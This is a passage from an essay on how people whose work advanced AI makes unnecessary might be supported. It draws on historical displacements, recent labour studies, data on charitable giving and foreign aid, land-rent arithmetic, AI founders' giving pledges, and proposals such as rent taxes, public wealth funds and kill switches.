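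Britain's population was also growing unusually fast. Crafts calculates from how wages had responded to population in earlier centuries that the extra people would have cut wages by about 25% by 1820, but wages rose by about 12%. The pause therefore seems to reflect population growth on the same land offsetting most of the gains from technology, more than machines making workers poorer. Earlier sections describe a similar contest between technology and population growth, but with AI workers, who could multiply much faster than the British did.

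Even Clark's estimate implies wage growth of only 0.6% a year. All these figures are averages, so they combine the building labourers who did well with the weavers who did not.

### Bootmakers and telephone operators

Some trades shrank without putting many people out of work. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study by Vipond, who used over 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911 to follow English bootmaking as it mechanised. About 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared, but few bootmakers lost their trade. The number of craftsmen fell because young men stopped entering the craft.

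Vipond's thesis, *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, attributes this to the slow spread of the machines. Existing bootmakers could serve the customers who still wanted the old skills, but newcomers had to look for work elsewhere.

American telephone operators had much less time. In 1920 an operator, usually a young woman, connected each call by plugging a wire into a board. Over the next twenty years AT&T installed switches that let callers dial for themselves, often converting a whole city at once. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in 1939.

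*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used these differences in timing to measure the effects. The study covered more than 2,800 smaller cities, 261 of which had converted by 1940, and followed individual women from one census to the next. After a city converted, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%.

Operators over 25 suffered most. Ten years later, they were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job than they would have been without the change. Operators of all ages who still worked were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. In a government survey of 78 women a year after they lost these jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had found work in other industries, and 27 had done neither.

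The next generation did much better. Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have jobs as before, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence of significantly lower wages. Many became typists and secretaries, while others took lower-paid restaurant work. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when employers had less use for more workers.

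Telephone operation made up about 2% of young women's jobs, whereas hand spinning had occupied 8% of the whole population. The growth of offices in the same cities also helped the operators. The spinners lived in villages, far from much of the new factory work.

### Land that earned more from sheep

People have also lost their livelihoods because someone else could use the land more profitably. AI's owners might displace farmers in the same way. From the late 18th century, sheep farmers offered landlords in the Scottish Highlands higher rents than the existing tenants could pay. Most of those tenants had no lasting right to their land. Between 1807 and 1821, managers of the Sutherland estate evicted several thousand people from its inland valleys, and in some places burned their houses.

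Highland landlords expected displaced tenants to find other work and gave many of them small plots on the coast, where families could fish or gather kelp, a seaweed whose ash went into soap and glass. While kelp was profitable, the landlords wanted to keep their workers and supported an 1803 law that made the voyage to America more expensive. After the Napoleonic Wars, cheaper materials ruined the kelp trade. When disease destroyed the potato crop in 1846, some landlords paid for their tenants to emigrate.

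Popular histories blame the Highland Clearances on the landlords' greed. Historians such as Eric Richards put more weight on population growth, which continued into the 1840s and would have forced many people off such poor land anyway. But population growth does not explain why the tenants had to leave the best valleys first.

English landlords had also replaced ploughland with sheep pasture in Tudor times, and Thomas More complained in 1516 that sheep were devouring people. The later enclosures had a different effect on jobs. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,200 acts that turned open fields and common land into private farms, covering about a fifth of England. Karl Marx believed that enclosure drove labourers off the land and into factories. Allen rejects this, pointing out that poor relief paid men to stay in the countryside. The historian J. D. Chambers argued in 1953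 that enclosed villages generally kept growing, because hedges, ditches and more intensive farming required labour.

Enclosure could make families poorer even if they kept their jobs. Jane Humphries estimated in 1990 that a cow grazing on common land could be worth almost half a labourer's wage. Families who lost their grazing had to rely on wages alone. Many received no land in return because they had used the commons by custom and could not prove a legal right.

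### The Bengal famine

In Bengal in 1943, people lost access to food within a few months. Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* puts the famine's death toll at two to three million, though other estimates range from 800,000 to 3.8 million.

In *Starvation and Exchange Entitlements* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen challenged the belief that people died in the Bengal famine of 1943 because there was too little food. By Sen's figures, the rice supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

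Sen looked instead at what each group could buy. The Second World War had brought military spending to Calcutta and raised many incomes there, and the government and large employers supplied city workers with cheap rice. Traders and households bought extra because they expected the price to rise. Wholesale rice went from about 13.5 rupees a maund (37 kilograms) in December 1942 to 37 rupees the following August. A farm labourer whose pay had not changed could buy little more than a third as much rice.

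When the price of food rose suddenly, people who grew rice, including sharecroppers who received part of the harvest, suffered much less than labourers, fishermen and craftsmen who had to buy their rice. Machines had not replaced the labourers, and landowners would need their skills for the next harvest, but the labourers had too little saved to survive until then.

Critics of Sen argue that the official harvest figures were too unreliable to rule out a serious shortage. A cyclone had struck the coast in October 1942, and the historian Mark Tauger argued in 2003 that a plant disease had destroyed much of the rice crop. Others blame the British authorities for using ships for the war when those ships could have brought in grain. If the harvest was much smaller than Sen thought, the famine is weaker evidence that people can starve even when there is enough food. It would still show that a shortage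 mainly hurts those with the least to spend.

### Relief, votes and emigration

English labourers had some protection against such a rise. From 1601, the law required every parish to support its poor out of a local property tax. From the 1790s, many parishes topped up low wages according to the price of bread, so a family's relief increased when food became more expensive. Scotland's poor law gave people who were fit to work no right to relief, which left evicted Highlanders dependent on landlords and charity. In 1834, after years of complaints about the cost, Parliament made relief in England much harder to get outside a workhouse.

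The Highlanders' position improved once they could vote. An 1884 law extended the vote to most male heads of household in the countryside, and the next year Highland voters elected several members of Parliament who campaigned for tenants' rights. Sixty-five years after the main Sutherland evictions, in 1886, Parliament gave small tenants in the Highlands secure possession of their land and let a public commission set fair rents.

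Sen later argued that famines do not happen in working democracies with a free press, because voters punish governments that let people starve. India has had severe droughts since independence in 1947, but no famine on the scale of Bengal's. When the harvest failed in Maharashtra in 1972 and 1973, the government hired millions of people for public works, which gave them money to buy food.

Emigration helped others. Mokyr and colleagues note that after 1840, British workers whose trades had disappeared could increasingly move to North America. This worked because employers there were short of labour and settlers could get land, much of which governments had taken from Native Americans. If advanced AI were available in every country, a displaced worker who moved abroad would face the same competition there.

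### Workers exposed to today's AI

Early evidence on AI resembles what happened to the bootmakers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. From late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations mostly kept their jobs, and pay changed little.

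Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom at technology companies could account for some of the decline. The researchers tried to exclude such causes by comparing workers within the same company, and they found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

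Humlum and Vestergaard found a more reassuring result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and ruled out average effects larger than 1% on earnings or hours. However, an average can hide a drop in hiring, because newcomers are a small part of the workforce. The data in both studies also predate the more capable AI systems of 2026.

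If companies keep hiring fewer beginners, the outcome will depend on what young people do instead. The young men who did not become bootmakers and the young women who did not become operators found other work because employers needed human abilities that no machine could supply more cheaply. Like Leontief, Mokyr and colleagues note that earlier machines replaced muscle rather than thought. In 2015 they found it "frighteningly plausible" that AI and robots would displace large numbers of workers, but added that similar predictions had often been wrong.

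Employers would no longer need human abilities, because advanced AI could do both the old jobs and the new ones. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for young women's labour after 1920 partly because so much of it had become available. If AI became even more plentiful, employers would have the same reason to find new uses for it.

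## How much generosity it would take, and how likely it is

If employers stopped needing human work, people without property would have to live on gifts and public payments. In January 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that very small amounts would be enough. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* made the case half-jokingly. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has promised a tenth of his wealth to people less fortunate, so the post said the worst its readers had to fear was owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. After some readers objected, Alexander restated the argument with numbers in *Open Thread 415*.

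### One percent, or a millionth

If the economy grew 100-fold, today's total income would be 1% of the new total, so redistributing 1% would keep everyone as well off as they are now. After millionfold growth, which Alexander associates with settling the solar system, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of their income through charity and 25% through government, so they could become far less generous and still redistribute enough in either case.

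Not every rich person would have to take part. If the owners of 5% of all wealth gave away a fifth of their income, they would supply the whole 1%. People with savings might need no help, since $25,000 in shares would become $2.5 million if share values grew as fast as the economy. But 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, according to Trammell, and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own.

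Alexander makes an exception for people who lose their jobs early, because they could run out of money before the growth arrives. At 20% a year, the economy would take 25 years to grow 100-fold, and after five years it would be only 2.5 times its old size. If wages made up 60% of income before the growth, and a third of workers lost theirs in those five years, replacing the lost wages would take 8% of the new income, eight times Alexander's 1%.

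Much of the 25% that Americans redistribute through government pays for retirees' pensions and health care. Working voters expect to retire themselves, so their support for this spending is weak evidence of what they would do for strangers.

### What land adds to the bill

Alexander's calculation assumes that prices will be no higher than they are now. But in an earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he expected land on Earth to "balloon in value" as people spread into space, because nobody can make more of it.

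A simple calculation, which is not Alexander's, shows how much this matters. Suppose people need a fraction f of the world's land, rents take a fraction g of all income, and every hectare costs the same. The rent on people's land is then

f × g × total income

so it takes up the fraction f × g of income, however large the economy grows. Growth does not make the land any more affordable, because rents rise along with income.

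Crops cover about 12% of the world's land, and owners of natural resources receive up to 5% of income, so leaving the cropland to humans would cost up to about 0.6% of income. If all income went to those owners, as it might once machines had filled the Earth, the cost would be 12%. The table shows how the cost depends on what people eat.

| How people get their food | Share of the world's land | Cost if rents take 5% of income | Cost if rents take all income |
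|---|---|---|---|
| Factories powered by solar panels | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Mostly grain, on excellent soil | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Today's cropland | 12% | 0.6% | 12% |
| Today's cropland and pasture | 36% | 1.8% | 36% |

After about 170-fold growth, the rent on today's cropland would exceed Alexander's entire sum. After millionfold growth, it would be at least 6,000 times that sum.

The top row covers a case in which factories could turn a tenth of their electricity into food energy, enough to give eight billion people a minimal diet. If such food became cheap and people were willing to eat it, land would no longer be much of an obstacle to generosity.

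The calculation is rough. It overstates the cost of cropland because the 5% includes payments for fuels and minerals, but it also understates that cost because good soil now rents for more than desert. The table leaves out the land under people's homes. People who already own enough land wouldn't need to be given any.

Savings would still protect people, though less than Alexander's figures suggest. At a 4% return, a $25,000 fund earns $1,000 a year, enough to rent 1.7 hectares of Midwestern corn land at $600 per hectare. If the fund and the rent both grew 100-fold, it would still rent 1.7 hectares, which feed about nine people at the world's average cropland use per person. If rents also rose from 5% of income to all of it, the fund would rent only 0.08 hectares, enough for one person to live on by eating mostly corn.

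### When sunlight in space is the scarce resource

An economy that had spread around the Sun might run short of sunlight rather than land. The fraction f would then be the share of the Sun's output that people need. The Earth receives 4.5 ten-billionths of that output, so letting all of that light through would cost 0.000000045% of income, even if all income went to paying for sunlight. Collectors near Mercury's orbit would have to leave a wider gap for that light, which would raise the cost to 0.0014% of income. That is still less than 1/400 of what today's cropland would cost if rents were 5% of income.

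Because industry has to start on Earth, the cost of sparing people's land would probably rise as machines filled the surface, then fall once most of the economy was in space. A wealth holder who would give up a millionth of a solar system might refuse to give up a tenth of the Earth's income a few decades earlier. An AI that owned property would face the same costs if it cared about people.

### What Americans and rich countries give

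Not all charitable giving goes to people in need. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Religious organisations received $152 billion, education $92 billion, and foundations, which mostly pass money on later, $79 billion. Human services, which includes food banks and shelters, received $99.5 billion, and international affairs $33 billion.

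Those last two categories make up about a fifth of all giving, or 0.4% of American income. The true figure for people in need could be higher, because churches run soup kitchens and universities offer scholarships. It could also be lower, because human services include youth clubs. Americans grew richer between 2000 and 2025, but the share of disposable income that individuals gave fell from 2.4% to 1.7%.

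Less of the money goes abroad. The governments of rich countries spent 0.26% of national income on foreign aid in 2025, down from 0.34% the year before (OECD 2026). Aid fell 23% after inflation, the largest fall on record, and the United States cut its aid by more than half. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7%.

Need explains only part of where aid goes. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, including money from EU institutions, which was more than these governments gave directly to all the least developed countries. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall to 0.21% of income by 2028. Direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26% in 2025 and is likely to fall by another 12% in 2026. Lower incomes don't explain the cuts, because total aid would have risen slightly in 2026 if donors had kept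 giving the same share of income.

| Payment | Share of income |
|---|---|
| US redistribution through government | 25% |
| Rent on today's cropland, if rents take all income | 12% |
| US charity for all causes | 2% |
| Rent on today's cropland, if rents take 5% of income | 0.6% |
| US charity for human services and international affairs | 0.4% |
| Rich countries' foreign aid in 2025 | 0.26% |
| Alexander's sum after millionfold growth | 0.0001% |

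Redistribution large enough for the worst case has only ever happened within countries, and people in poor countries would depend on the much smaller sums that cross borders. Trammell expects poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones after full automation, because their main asset has been cheap labour. Some have valuable land or minerals, but foreigners often own these, including about half of South Africa's natural resources.

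### What the richest people give

In 2010 Bill Gates and Warren Buffett founded the Giving Pledge, whose signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death. The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* found that, of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year, only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half by 2025. Of the 22 American signers who had died, eight had kept the promise.

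The institute campaigns for higher taxes on wealth, and some of its figures make the signers' giving look worse than it is. It reports that 32 of the original signers were still billionaires and had become 166% richer since 2010, after inflation. That figure leaves out seven who had dropped below a billion dollars largely by giving money away. Living signers can also still keep the promise in their wills.

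Much of the money has yet to be passed on. About 80% of the $206 billion that the original signers have given went to private foundations, which American law requires to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. The largest foundations paid out a median of 5.1% in 2024, when foundations earned an estimated 12% on their investments, according to *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026). Foundations set up by the living signers paid out more, with a median of 9.2% in 2023. Donors can also use donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for later gifts and have no minimum payout. In 2025, four of the largest providers held $6.84 for every dollar they paid out.

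Individual donors vary widely in how much they give. The financier George Soros never signed the pledge but has given away 76% of his fortune by Forbes's count, while Buffett has given away 30%, Fortune (2026) reported. Buffett has donated more than $60 billion since 2006, but his shares gained value faster than he gave them away, according to Lichtenberg's *'The man who dies rich dies disgraced'* (2026). Jeff Bezos gave away less than 0.3% of his Amazon shares in 2026, according to John's *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026* (2026). His former wife, MacKenzie Scott, has given away more than $26 billion within a few years, mostly without telling charities how to use it.

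Even very generous people may not spend their money on keeping others fed. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie gave away about 90% of his fortune before he died in 1919, and his gifts included 2,509 libraries, a concert hall and a university.

Scott is unusual. American families with more than $500 million gave about 1.2% of their assets in both 2017 and 2023, while their fortunes grew by 9% a year or more. *Most billionaires are stuck in 'slow philanthropy'* (Lake, 2026) takes these figures from Bridgespan, a consulting firm for charities. Some donors insist on approving every grant, and many are more afraid of wasting money on a charity that fails than of making a bad investment.

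Yet 1.2% of assets is about 13% of a 9% return. If everyone who owned capital in an automated economy gave at that rate, all of it to people in need, the gifts would cover the rent on today's cropland even if all income went to rents. If returns were higher, the gifts might not be enough. If capital earned 20% and its owners still gave 1.2% of their assets, the gifts would come to 6% of income. If only a fifth of that went to people in need, as with American charity today, they would receive little more than 1% of income.

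### The pledges from Anthropic

People who are getting rich from AI have promised much more than that. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. When the company went public in November 2026, those shares were worth $112 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company is also putting 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit and matching its employees' donations. It says that, in all, roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good.

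Divided among the world's eight billion people, $112 billion would give each person a one-time payment of $14, while a healthy diet costs about $1,560 a year. But the pledge is a fraction of a fortune, so it would grow as the fortune grew. The $112 billion is about 7.5% of the company's value. If a single company with such pledges one day earned all the world's income, its founders' gifts could cover the 0.6% for cropland twelve times over, but not the 12%. The full 20% could cover both.

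The founders' pledges are not binding. Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. They cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering. The company has not announced a timetable for its own fund either. ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) reports that the fund "might explore" payments to specific groups, such as workers who lose out to AI.

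Anthropic's founders have some reasons to keep their 80% giving pledge. Amodei has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The founders would also lose little power by giving, because each could give away 98% of their shares and still help to cast the founders' controlling vote (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their money, but he thinks the dangers and promise of AI might spur this group to act faster.

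Promises about AI wealth have changed before. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to a nonprofit. It later moved to drop the cap. Alexander thought the original arrangement was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, and feared that the new one would let investors keep almost everything while paying for a few hospitals.

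### Why savers outgrow givers

Generous wealth holders may own less of the world over time. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel expect that after full automation, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who were richest at the start and saved the most.

Several things have kept this from happening so far. When rich people build up capital faster than the workforce grows, there are fewer workers to use each machine, so returns on capital fall and wages rise. New entrepreneurs also overtake old money, and heirs squander fortunes. But if machines can run themselves, extra capital keeps earning a good return. AI would also do the work of entrepreneurs, and trusts can stop heirs from spending. A family that gave away its fortune would have no way to earn another.

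Suppose two wealth holders start with equal fortunes, and each earns 20% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other gives away a quarter of each year's income, so the second fortune grows by 15% a year.

| Years | Giver's share of their joint wealth | Gifts as a share of their joint income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 9.9% |
| 25 | 26% | 6.4% |
| 50 | 11% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 0.35% |

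After 50 years, the giver holds about a tenth of the joint wealth. The yearly gifts are more than 1,000 times as large as at the start, and would buy that much more of anything whose price had not changed. If rents had risen as fast as the pair's joint income, though, the gifts would cover the rent on only about a fifth as much land as at the start.

Savers gain on givers much more slowly when the givers give away only a small share of their income. Someone who gave away 0.6% of their income would still hold 49% of the joint wealth after 50 years. The saver's heirs must also stay equally frugal for generations, whether by choice or because a trust forces them to. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments could slow the process by making rich individuals spend a minimum share of their wealth, as foundations must.

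### Giving later

Givers can keep up with savers by investing their money and giving it away later. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to charitable trusts and foundations that spend slowly. The 5% minimum annual payout for American foundations would barely slow their growth if returns were several times higher.

A trust that reinvested everything at 20% a year for 50 years would grow to 9,100 times its original sum. If it then gave away 5% of that in one year, it would give more that year than the giver in the table gave in all 50.

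Hungry people cannot wait that long. In Bengal in 1943, labourers who could not afford rice starved within months. Waiting also gains nothing if people need land and rents rise by 20% a year too, because the trust's money will rent no more land in 50 years than it would today. A trust that starts giving also falls behind those still saving, so its trustees always have a reason to delay giving for another year.

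Donors can also change their minds in the meantime. Buffett gave $48 billion to the Gates Foundation, then redirected his fortune to his family's charities in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation*). Carnegie thought rich people should give during their lives, partly so they could see the results and correct their mistakes.

A donor who expected land to become scarce could buy it early and put it in a trust that let people farm it. At the Texas average of $5,214 an acre, $112 billion would buy 8.7 million hectares, although buying that much would push up the price. If all of that land could grow crops, it would feed about 46 million people at the world's average use of cropland per person. Because the trust would already own the land, it would never have to keep up with rising rents. But each year its trustees would turn down more money from AI's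 owners, and a government that wanted the land for solar panels would have more to gain from taking it.

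## What would keep support going when owners no longer need workers

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest rather than his benevolence. A donor who keeps paying for strangers' food, or a trust that keeps refusing offers for its farmland, acts from benevolence. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 online essay, argues that ordinary people have prospered since the Industrial Revolution largely because owners needed them, and that advanced AI would end this.

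Machines multiplied what a worker could do but could not run without workers, so owners had to pay for labour. As machines became more complicated, owners also gained from schools that taught workers to read. Workers could demand a larger share by refusing to work.

Suppose a factory takes in $1 million a day, pays $600,000 of it in wages and keeps the rest as profit. A strike costs the owner $400,000 a day, so the owner has good reason to offer higher wages. If machines could do all the work for $100,000 a day, the owner would make $900,000 a day without the workers, and a strike would only make the owner dismiss them sooner.

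Owners who no longer need workers' labor might not need them as customers either. In the essay's example, 10,000 people own all the machines and trade only with one another. Their factories could stop making cheap shoes and make whatever the 10,000 wanted, such as spacecraft or more machines. Revolt would also be harder, because robot soldiers would not change sides out of sympathy with the crowd.

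Being needed has never been enough by itself to protect workers. Slave owners and feudal lords needed labour, and they used force to get it. Workers gained most where they could also leave, organise and vote, so by ending the need for their labour, AI would remove one of several protections.

Workers' leverage might grow before it disappears. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, find that as long as some essential tasks still require people, workers move into those tasks and earn high pay. If machines did everything at an airport except air traffic control, a few controllers could still close it, but they would lose that power once machines could do their job too.

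### States that live on oil

Rudolf Laine applied the same reasoning to governments in an essay that became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, a series co-written with Luke Drago. Modern governments tax workers' pay, so they recover some of what they spend on schools when the pupils grow up and work. A government funded by taxes on a few AI companies would lose that reason to build schools. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) similarly expect such a government to have little incentive to give its citizens a say. Laine accepts that moral ideas and growing wealth also made governments kinder, and AI could bring much more wealth.

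The series compares this future to life in countries that depend on oil or minerals, where people often stay poor. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has enormous mineral deposits, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway's oil fund, by contrast, holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer comparison because each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, partly because its large oil income did not begin until the 1990s.

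The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, think that oil-rich rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, took power in 1970 during a rebellion. If Eibl and Hertog are right, people can have leverage over a ruler who does not need their work, but that leverage would shrink if robots could put down a revolt.

Democracy seems to help if it is established before the resource wealth arrives. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already highly democratic did not. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to prove that institutions made the difference.

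AI income could also be less secure than oil income, because an AI company, unlike an oil field, could move abroad or be made obsolete by a rival's better technology. Competition between AI companies might also keep their profits low and leave a government with less revenue. On the other hand, oil states still need people as soldiers, police and clerks. Advanced AI could do those jobs too, so a government would need its citizens even less than Equatorial Guinea's does.

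### Support for people whose work nobody needs

Rich countries already pay large sums to people who are old, disabled or destitute. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) use this to argue that the leverage argument may be too fatalistic, because nothing rules out a society that supports unproductive people indefinitely.

Support for people born with severe disabilities is better evidence than pensions that societies will keep supporting people whose work they don't need, since most taxpayers know they will never be in the same position and most recipients will never repay it. But these recipients are a small part of the population, and the governments that support them still depend on workers. No country has had to keep up such payments after nearly everyone stopped working.

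Redistribution should also do less economic harm once the economy no longer depends on human work. If a government takes 70% of wages, some people work less and there is less to share. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) concludes that governments could redistribute more without this problem, and suggests relying mainly on taxes on spending. A tax that doubled all prices would take half of a rich person's spending but would not discourage saving, because saved money would face the same tax when it was spent. Trammell adds that voters tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

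Taxing capital itself would be harder, because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax. If the investor earns 5% a year and puts all new money into the other country, it takes nearly a decade for that country to hold twice as much of the capital as the country that raised its tax. At a 100% annual return, it takes less than a year. Trammell expects governments to need a common tax, but a country that refused to join might soon outgrow all the others and no longer be deterred by their sanctions.

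### Votes and the power to disrupt

*What is Work For?* (2026) summarises theories in which workers who lose income to technology demand more public spending and vote for parties that favour it. If almost everyone lost their job, those voters would be an overwhelming majority. Their majority would protect people only where votes decide who governs, and in the early 2020s only about 13% of the world's people lived in liberal democracies.

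AI might also make votes easier to steer. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval for its policies but does not know which policies it will want next. A public split 51 to 49 suits this elite because persuading a few people is enough to change the result. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite moves the public towards such a split faster. With two rival elites, the outcome is less certain because the other side could also easily win over a divided public.

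Trammell argues that people can have power because they can destroy things, even if nobody needs their work. A worker who could engineer a virus might in principle demand $100,000 a year not to release it. Trammell isn't recommending blackmail, but suggests that societies could deliberately create safer ways for ordinary people to disrupt production, much as people took up exercise after machines took over physical work.

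A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in a comment on Trammell's essay that a virus threatens people far more than it threatens a government run by machines. If the threat worked, the government would have a reason to keep fewer people, or to keep them where they could do no harm. So any power to disrupt would have to be strong enough to matter, but not so dangerous that those in charge would rather remove the people who held it.

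### Who could end each arrangement

Trammell and Ho rank five arrangements by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the income.

| Arrangement | What people would have | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts | Each donor |
| Basic income | A regular payment from the government | The government |
| Public wealth fund | Benefits from investments the government owns | The government |
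| Individually owned capital | Shares in their own names | The government, by seizing them, or the holders, by selling |
| The same, with kill switches | Machines they could turn off | Anyone able to seize the machines or disable the switches |

A government could let a basic income shrink relative to the economy without abolishing it. Growiec and colleagues warn that owners would lobby for it to grow more slowly than their profits. If a basic income started at 10% of all income and rose by 10% a year while the economy grew by 20%, it would fall to 1.8% of all income after 20 years. If rents had kept pace with the economy, the payment would then rent less than a fifth as much land as it did at the start.

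A public wealth fund owns shares, so it receives dividends even if a company moves abroad. *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national fund of this kind, paid for partly by AI companies, that would pay citizens directly. A government can still cut such payments. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the yearly dividend from the state's oil fund by about half because the state was short of money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

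If people owned the shares themselves, a government could stop the income only by taking their property, which is usually harder than cutting a benefit. American law requires the government to compensate people when it takes their property, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to future Social Security payments. Companies could still hold back dividends, and small shareholders might have little say.

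Owners can also sell their holdings. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply, and a few businessmen soon controlled much of the country's industry. Growiec and colleagues conclude that people should not be able to transfer such holdings. That restriction would remove some of the freedom that makes ownership attractive.

*The benevolence of the butcher* says ordinary shares would be "just pieces of paper" if a few people controlled the AI. It suggests giving everyone part of a cryptographic key that the AI would need before accepting an order. Millions of people acting together could then stop the system, as in a general strike, but no single person could. The author does not know how to make this work, and the owners might build another AI that needed no key. Trammell and Ho include kill switches to show how far control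 could go, but admit that such switches sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous.

### Gifts that owners enforce on one another

Trammell and Ho also describe a "philanthropic equilibrium", in which owners give because other owners would stop cooperating with them if they did not. Suppose ten owners each gain $100 billion a year from trading with the rest, and each gives $5 billion to people without property. An owner who stopped giving would save $5 billion but lose $100 billion. As long as each expects the others to enforce the custom, all ten keep giving, even if none of them cares about the recipients.

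But all ten would be $5 billion a year richer if they agreed to drop the custom and kept trading. They might agree to this in a single meeting, or the custom could collapse by accident, for example if one owner stopped giving during a crisis and the others were too busy to respond. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on the custom.

They point out that taxes work similarly. When a rich person cheats, other rich people's taxes help fund the courts that pursue the cheat. Taxes are still sturdier than the custom, because the rules are public and the people who receive the money can vote on them.

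### Land titles and taxes on rent

Rising rents can leave a cash payment too small to live on, so some proposals protect people's access to land and energy directly. A family that owns enough land to feed itself does not have to outbid anyone for that land. It could still lose the land through debt, taxes or compulsory purchase, or sell it and spend the money. Laws can give tenants some of the same protection. An 1886 law in Scotland, for example, gave Highland tenants secure possession at fair rents. Neither form of protection helps people in cities who have no farmland.

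A tax on rents could help support workers whom owners no longer need. On the made-up farm with a machine worker, the landowner received 160 sacks of grain in rent. If the government took 128 of them, the owner would still rather keep 32 than leave the field empty, and the tax would not reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax other things in fixed supply, such as radio frequencies and orbital slots for satellites.

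The tax cannot exceed the rent, because nobody would want to own land that cost more than it earned. Trammell therefore expects the tax to raise too little to contain inequality as long as natural resources earn no more than about 5% of income. The table shows how much an 80% tax on rents would raise as resources became scarcer, and what renting today's cropland would cost if all land were equally valuable.

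| Resource share of income | Tax revenue, share of income | Rent on today's cropland, share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 16% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 40% | 6% |
| 100% | 80% | 12% |

The revenue keeps pace with the cost of land in every row, because both depend on rents. A basic income that rose only with prices or wages would not do this.

The tax would be least adequate early on. If resources kept today's share of income, it would raise 4% of income. After five years of rapid growth, replacing a third of workers' wages could take 8%, twice what the tax would raise. After 100-fold growth, 4% of income would be four times the world's entire income today.

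The 5% leaves out the land under homes and offices. Kumhof, Tideman and colleagues find in *Post-Corona Balanced-Budget Super-Stimulus* that land makes up more than half of all nonfinancial assets in the United States, so a land tax there could raise much more. But city land is valuable mainly because people want to be near their jobs and other people. Trammell expects the extra revenue to shrink if businesses can put their machines anywhere.

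A rent tax can also threaten the families that land titles protect. Suppose farmland rents for $300,000 a hectare per year and a person lives off 0.19 hectares they own. An 80% tax would cost them $45,600 a year. If the government paid out all the revenue equally, anyone whose land was worth less than the average per person would get back more than they paid. But if the government later kept the tax and stopped the payments, the person living off 0.19 hectares would probably have to sell. Exempting a small plot for each person would avoid this.

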